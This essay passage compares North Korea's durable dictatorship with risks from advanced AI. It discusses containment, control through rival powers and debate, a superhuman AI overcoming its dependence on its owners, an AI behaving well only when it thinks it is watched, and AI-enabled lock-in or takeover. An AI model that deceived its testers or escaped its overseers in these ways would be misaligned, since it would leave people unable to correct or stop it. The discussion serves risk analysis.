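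Caplan later argued in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism* that revolutions select for bloodthirsty true believers, but later generations of dictators are usually milder because stable regimes attract cautious opportunists. He thought hereditary rulers were the most likely to give up power peacefully because they do not have to win a contest for it. One reader, KevinDC, suggested the opposite for North Korea. In this account, dictators like Stalin leave milder successors because they eliminate anyone as ruthless as themselves, but a dynasty can choose an heir who is just as brutal. Another reader, John Alcorn, doubted this because a family offers few candidates and brutality may skip a generation.

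The two Kim successions fit KevinDC's account better than Caplan's, though both involve the same family and Caplan was describing a tendency. The wider evidence is mixed. In the postwar data of Geddes and colleagues, autocratic monarchies ended in eight countries and democracy replaced them only in Nepal, which hardly suggests that monarchs are unusually ready to give up power. But the data begin in 1946, long after several European kings had accepted limits on their power.

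Caplan may still be right about most totalitarian regimes, since Stalin's and Mao's successors behaved much as he described. North Korea shows that a family can avoid that outcome for at least two generations without new technology to solve the succession problem or a world government to remove the competition. The regime has still lasted far less than the thousand years that worried Caplan.

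## Whether containment counts as control, and what carries over to AI

One could argue that North Korea is under control, even though the Kims may rule for decades more, because stronger states have contained it and containment is a kind of control.

### The case that containment worked

An optimist can cite North Korea as evidence that humanity can survive failing to control a hostile agent. The country is poor, and it has conquered no one since the armistice of 1953. Its worst crimes have mostly stayed inside its borders, where about one in 300 of the world's people live. South Koreans built one of the richest countries in Asia within range of its artillery. OHCHR reports that in 2024 the North Korean government abandoned its long-held goal of reunifying Korea.

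The optimist can add that outsiders chose containment because the alternatives were worse. American presidents considered attacking and decided that the likely harm was too great. Removing a regime can also create new dangers. A commenter on *Prevent stable global totalitarian regimes through uncensorable broadcasts*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought an unstable nuclear dictatorship might be worse than a stable one. Kim might use nuclear weapons if an uprising was about to overthrow him, and a general who replaced him might start a war believing he could win.

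This is a good defense of how outsiders behaved. But it depends on the regime having made itself too dangerous to remove, and a badly motivated AI would have reason to do the same.

### What containment left undone

Containment did nothing for North Koreans. People who later escaped told OHCHR that they had felt hopeful when Kim Jong Un took power. In April 2012 he promised that citizens would not have to "tighten their belts" again. Purges began in mid-2013, and by the end of the 2010s the state controlled people's lives more completely than it had in decades, partly through surveillance technology.

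Whether this counts against the optimist depends on whose safety matters. A state has a border, so most of humanity can be on the safe side of it. An AI that ran on computers all over the world, or controlled supplies that everyone needed, might leave nobody outside its reach. People would have to contain such a system within particular machines. If they failed, everyone could end up like the North Koreans, but with nowhere to escape to.

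Containment also did not stop the regime's power from growing. According to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026), SIPRI's estimate of its warheads rose by ten in one year. The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that South Korea's defense minister, Ahn Gyu-back, gave parliament that range in August, shortly after Trump put the number at 57. Some of the difference may come from whether people count unused material.

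The optimist is therefore right that North Korea has done limited harm abroad, but wrong about the harm it could do. On December 2, Shin Seung-ki of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses told a forum in Seoul that Kim might use nuclear weapons through a mistake or misjudgment, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. In SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), Matt Korda warned more generally that leaders of authoritarian nuclear states may not receive accurate information in a crisis. This is a serious worry in North Korea, where officials once borrowed grain from each other to hide bad harvests.

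Even a small yearly risk of nuclear war becomes large if containment has to last a long time. A 0.5% yearly chance of nuclear war in Korea would become about 22% over fifty years. Containment ends well only if the regime falls or softens before such a war starts. If we use the rough estimate that a totalitarian regime has a 2.7% chance of ending each year, the chance that war comes first would be 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 2.7), or about 16%. With a war risk of 0.1% a year, it would be about 4%. Nobody knows the true risk of nuclear war, and the calculation assumes that the regime can end without one, although its weapons might be most dangerous in its last days.

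Switching from containment to removal also became harder. An invasion of the North like the one in 1950, or the air strike planned in 1994, would now risk a nuclear attack. Governments that delay removing a dangerous agent keep the option only if the agent doesn't grow stronger in the meantime.

### Which meaning of "checked" survives

North Korea is a counterexample to the claim that dangerous states improve their behavior. It does not disprove the claim that such states eventually end, but only because that claim sets no deadline.

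The claim that others limit the harm such states do is only partly true of North Korea. For 73 years, other states have kept it from conquering anyone, even as its ability to kill people abroad has grown enormously. This achievement shows that others can survive a hostile agent without reforming it, but not that the arrangement will last. Containment has also weakened, since North Korea's hackers steal from foreigners and its troops have fought for Russia.

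Containing a state also requires someone strong enough to do it. South Korea had the United States as an ally, but people facing a very capable AI might have no ally strong enough to contain it.

### Setting one power against another

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, has worried about how few examples there are of "more intelligent things being controlled by… less intelligent things". Bowkis (2025) answers in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?* that people already control states and corporations, which combine the skills and knowledge of many individuals and so can do what no individual can. They could also do enormous damage, but people have steered them mostly, though imperfectly, to humanity's benefit.

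Bowkis then qualifies this by saying that a few people can control a state only by getting a similarly powerful entity to reward or punish it. His examples are sanctions between states and European Union laws against misinformation on social media. He accepts that such measures do not always work.

North Korea's citizens, acting alone, have won only small concessions. An American-led army and a joint delegation from Moscow and Beijing came closest to removing or correcting Kim Il Sung.

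But comparable power was not enough to control North Korea. The United States is far stronger, and it has not been able to end the regime or disarm it. Strong states also rescued the Kims. China sent an army in 1950 because it feared the United States, and Russia protected Kim Jong Un from UN investigators while buying his artillery shells. In a world with several great powers, a dangerous state may find patrons as well as enemies.

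Similarly, a government or company that feared falling behind might shelter a dangerous AI system because the system gave it an advantage over a rival. It could do this without liking the system, just as Mao protected North Korea without liking Kim. Other powerful AIs would then offer little protection unless their owners were willing to act together.

If no comparable power exists, Bowkis's method cannot be used. People would have to rely on the AI wanting what they want or needing something they can withhold. They might also try to prevent any one system from getting so far ahead. Bowkis suggests building rival powers deliberately. In a method called *debate*, two equally capable AI models argue against each other before a human judge, and each gains only if the other loses. The hope is that a model will find it easier to expose its opponent's lie than to get away with its own. Bowkis concedes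 that people may not be able to judge a debate between two very powerful models.

The Kims have used a cruder version of this approach for decades. Kim Jong Un alone is much weaker than his army, but he controls it by having political officers, secret police and commanders watch each other. This may be a better answer to Hinton than the example of the state as a whole, because it shows how a weak party can control a strong one from the inside. It works because officers fear punishment and cannot safely find out whom to trust. AI systems might have neither weakness, especially if the watchers are copies of the system they watch. Even with people, the method may once have nearly failed, if the story of the Sixth Corps plot is true.

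### Many minds are not one great mind

The argument from states assumes that states are superhuman. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, explains that organizations are superhuman only at some kinds of work. They are strongly superhuman at work that many people can do in parallel. For example, Boeing can design a far better airliner than any single engineer could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had entered a contest at the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than choose its best player. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against a team drawn from the whole world.

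Arbital compares AI with corporations, but its point also applies to North Korea. A state can divide the work of building reactors, tunnels and missiles among thousands of people. Deciding when to provoke, negotiate or retreat is harder to divide, like choosing moves in Go, and the Kims and a few advisers made those decisions. Outsiders therefore failed to remove an opponent that was no more intelligent than the Kims and their advisers.

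North Korea's leaders are about as intelligent as the people trying to control them, which weakens the optimist's comparison. Even a successful defense against North Korea would be weak evidence that people could defend against something much smarter than themselves. It also makes the failure more worrying, because people could not stop an opponent of their own intelligence. But the pessimist's comparison is limited too. North Korea survived largely because of its position beside China, its artillery near Seoul and the rivalry between its patrons, and an AI might have none of these protections.

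The people in an organization also think at human speed, however many of them there are. In October 1950, Mao first refused to help Kim, then agreed to send troops less than two weeks later, just in time to save Kim. If an AI thought a hundred times as fast as people, two weeks of deliberation in a foreign capital would give it the equivalent of almost four years to prepare. It would still have to wait for factories, ships and human helpers, so its advantage would be greatest in planning, persuasion and computer attacks.

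An organization cannot redesign its members, and they have interests of their own. Kim can bribe, frighten and indoctrinate officials, but their children still watch American films. Even a tobacco company's employees might refuse to help destroy the world, because they live in it too. According to Arbital, an AI could improve the basic methods by which it thinks, run one much larger mind instead of a committee, and add copies of itself that cooperate perfectly.

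Finally, a corporation operates among governments and other companies that are as large and clever as it is. An AI, according to Arbital, could get far ahead of its rivals if it became able to improve itself quickly. A lead of two calendar months might then be decisive. This depends on how much each improvement helps with the next, which we cannot learn from the history of states.

Arbital concludes that it would be a mistake to call corporations superintelligences in order to show that AI is no more dangerous than they are, because corporations lack most of the features that make superintelligence frightening. This seems true of states too. But it does not mean that AI must be more dangerous than states, since some of the differences between them favor people.

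### AI systems start out dependent

The most important difference in people's favor is that AI systems begin with almost nothing of their own. People own the computers the systems run on, supply the electricity and can switch both off. Kim Il Sung began with a territory, a population and the support of the Soviet army. An AI could gain his kind of independence only after getting control of machines that its owners could not reach.

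People can also inspect an AI far more thoroughly than they can inspect a ruler. Stalin could not test how Kim Il Sung would behave in power before choosing him. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, point out that developers could test an AI in many simulated situations, including high-stakes ones designed to bring out bad behavior, and might eventually be able to read its thoughts directly.

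Arbital replies that a strongly superhuman mind could quickly overcome its "initial material disadvantages". It might design organisms or tiny machines to do its physical work, or manipulate people into doing it. Once it no longer needed anyone's cooperation, it would have no reason to bargain. This requires abilities far beyond those of any human organization, so the reply is weakest for the less capable systems that would come first.

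North Korea's history suggests a less speculative reply, which is that dependence gives a supplier power only if the supplier is willing to accept the consequences of using it. North Korea depended heavily on its patrons in 1956, yet they left Kim Il Sung in charge because they feared what might follow his removal. China has not used its control of the country's oil supply to stop the weapons program either.

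The owner of a profitable AI could be in a similar position. Switching it off would be easy, but the owner would lose the income, and customers might lose services they relied on. In 1956, Kim gave in to the Soviet and Chinese envoys, then went back on his word once they had left. An AI that behaved well only when it thought people were watching would be similarly hard to catch by testing.

The advantage remains despite these replies, because owners can cut off a computer in minutes, whereas removing Kim might have started another war. But the advantage is greatest at the beginning, and the people who have it must be willing to act before they are sure they need to.

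### What rulers still need from people

Even a totalitarian state like North Korea needs people to staff its security forces. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve human interests partly because they need human labor, taxes and soldiers. Like elections, this dependence matters, but people hardly notice it because it has never been absent.

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the security forces can overthrow a ruler, or stand aside while others do, if he harms them or their families too much. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders. AI could weaken both restraints by taking over surveillance, policing and fighting. A government might then detect and stop unrest before it became dangerous. Governments would adopt such systems partly because their rivals were doing so.

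An AI that obeyed a dictator perfectly would pose a different danger from one that seized power for itself. Kim, for example, could remain in charge, and the AI would be a disaster for the people he ruled even though it was a technical success.

North Korea is a difficult case for this theory. Kulveit and colleagues write that systems that relied on people eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. In the 1990s the North Korean state let hundreds of thousands of people starve, and it still exists nearly thirty years later. If needing people did not restrain the state then, one might think that AI would remove a restraint that hardly existed.

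That would go too far, because the state's dependence on people did help North Koreans in smaller ways. Soldiers and officials took bribes to overlook hidden grain and illegal journeys, and in 2010 the government let the markets reopen, partly because it could not feed people without traders. None of this threatened Kim's rule, but it helped many people stay alive. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI systems under firm control would not be corrupt. That would be a benefit in most countries, but in North Korea it would remove one of the few ways people can evade the state's controls.

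Their example of *rentier states* also fits. These governments rely on income such as oil revenue, so they need less from their citizens and can ignore them. North Korea increasingly earns foreign money from stolen cryptocurrency and arms sales to Russia. This income may make it easier for Kim to control private trade, although the crackdown on trade began before the Russian money arrived.

A ruler who automated the police would still have to trust the engineers who trained and maintained the system. They could make it loyal to themselves, or it could turn out to have goals that nobody intended. Kim might be replacing a few thousand officers, whom he knows how to watch, with a machine he does not understand. Automation would make revolts much harder, but it would reduce a ruler's risk of a coup only if he could verify whom the system obeyed.

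### How AI could remove the old causes of collapse

Finnveden and colleagues ask why past governments have not lasted and whether AI could remove each cause. They describe their list of causes as incomplete. They assume *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

| Cause of instability | What happened in North Korea | How AI could remove it |
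|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | An American-led army nearly ended the regime in 1950 | Help create a world government, leaving no outside enemies |
| Aging and death | Two rulers died, and their sons kept the system | Run the government with systems that do not age |
| New technology and social change | Trade, phones and foreign films loosened control for a time | Give one power such a lead that no invention could help its rivals enough |
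| Rebellion | No revolt spread, and no coup is known to have come close | Replace the people who might rebel or let others rebel |

A ruler might not gain much from solving only one of these problems. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by Anders Sandberg that ending aging would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer, presumably because dictators usually lose power for other reasons first. The Kims are unusual, since both of Kim Jong Un's predecessors died in office. 80,000 Hours repeats an account that Kim Il Sung funded longevity research and received blood transfusions from young Koreans. The regime continued after his death.

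Stored copies could preserve a ruler's goals more reliably than a son could. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of corruption, the chance that most are corrupted is about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five. Keeping the copies in different places also protects them from fires and earthquakes.

Copying preserves information, but an AI has to learn about the world to act in it, and learning might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several remedies. An institution could start a fresh copy with the original values whenever it faced an important decision. It could have many copies with slightly different experiences vote, or have other systems supervise those that had learned the most. As a last resort, it could forbid any line of thought that might change the AI's values. North Korea's party wanted an heir who would never betray the founder, and an AI with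 a stored copy of the founder's goals would come much closer to that than any child.

Lock-in through AI would first require a system that reliably pursues the goals it is given, and nobody yet knows how to build one. Finnveden and colleagues think this problem is easier to solve for lock-in than for ordinary use, because human-level systems would be enough and a dominant institution could ban more capable competitors. If people never solve it but keep building stronger systems, Finnveden and colleagues expect that the systems would probably end up ruling instead.

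They also claim only that such stability is possible, and don't estimate how likely it is. In their clearest case, most of the world's economic and military powers first agree to create a permanent institution and give it the means to defend itself. Great powers that could not agree to keep a panel of sanctions experts seem unlikely to agree to that soon. But the barrier is political, and one power with a large enough technological lead might not need the others to agree.

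If Finnveden and colleagues are right, the history of fallen regimes is a poor guide to a world with AGI. The base rate comes from regimes that had foreign rivals, mortal rulers and human soldiers. It would still apply to governments that kept those weaknesses, so a forecaster would have to estimate how many of the weaknesses AI would remove, and how soon.

### North Korea as an example of lock-in

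Some writers treat North Korea as a small model of what permanent tyranny could look like. *Prevent stable global totalitarian regimes through uncensorable broadcasts* describes its oppression as so sophisticated that a worldwide regime of the same kind might last a very long time. The paper sees the main threat to the Kims as the better life visible outside the country, above all in South Korea. People under a world regime would have no other country to compare with their own, so the paper proposes sending them messages from the past. It suggests, for example, a satellite that returns every hundred years and projects the messages onto the moon.

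A reply in the same discussion adds that a world regime would not need a real army, since it would have no foreign enemies. Its soldiers could serve only to control the population, and would have less power to seize the government. If so, a global version of North Korea would be more stable than North Korea itself.

But the outside world has also kept North Korea going by sending troops, food and oil, and foreign enemies give the Kims an excuse for hardship. A regime that ruled the whole world and ruined its economy would have no neighbors to rescue it. So it is unclear whether North Korea would be more or less stable without the rest of the world, unless AI made its economy productive enough to do without help.

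Finnveden and colleagues call a feature of the world locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run. North Korea does not meet this standard. It has about a 24% chance of ending within ten years, based on the rough estimate for totalitarian regimes, and nobody can say with confidence what Korea will look like in a century. 80,000 Hours lists world domination as one of the steps to permanent totalitarianism, and the regime has never come close to it. The organization's very simple calculation puts the chance of all the steps happening below 1%.

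Even within North Korea, much has changed. In *The Mystery of North Korea*, Lankov describes how the state's near-total control over society began to disintegrate after 30 to 35 years. The state has since recovered much of that control. Official ideology has shifted too. The BTI Project, a German survey of political and economic change, notes that the main report to the 2021 party congress did not mention *Juche*, Kim Il Sung's doctrine of self-reliance, or *Songun*, the policy of putting the military first. The Kim family's claim to rule by bloodline survived, as did the political prison camps.

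North Korea is a better example of a ruling family entrenching itself than of anyone locking in a set of values. A family can hold power for a long time while changing what it says it believes, and its subjects may gain nothing from the change. This matters for AI because a ruler that could never be removed would be dangerous even if its ideas kept changing. The risk of lock-in is therefore broader than the case people sometimes imagine, in which a machine guards a fixed ideology forever.

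A related question is whether better tools could have made such a regime permanent. In *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, another discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one respondent doubts that current technology could support a stable global tyranny, but fears that new inventions will shift the balance toward central power, as twentieth-century inventions first made totalitarianism possible. One of the respondent's examples is China's use of AI to recognize the faces and gaits of Uighurs.

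North Korea's recent history gives this fear some support. Phones first helped traders evade the state, but the state later used the phones to watch them. The same could happen with AI. 80,000 Hours thinks AI might also help people share information and organize resistance, but the North Korean government decides which phones people may buy and what software they run, and it would presumably do the same with AI.
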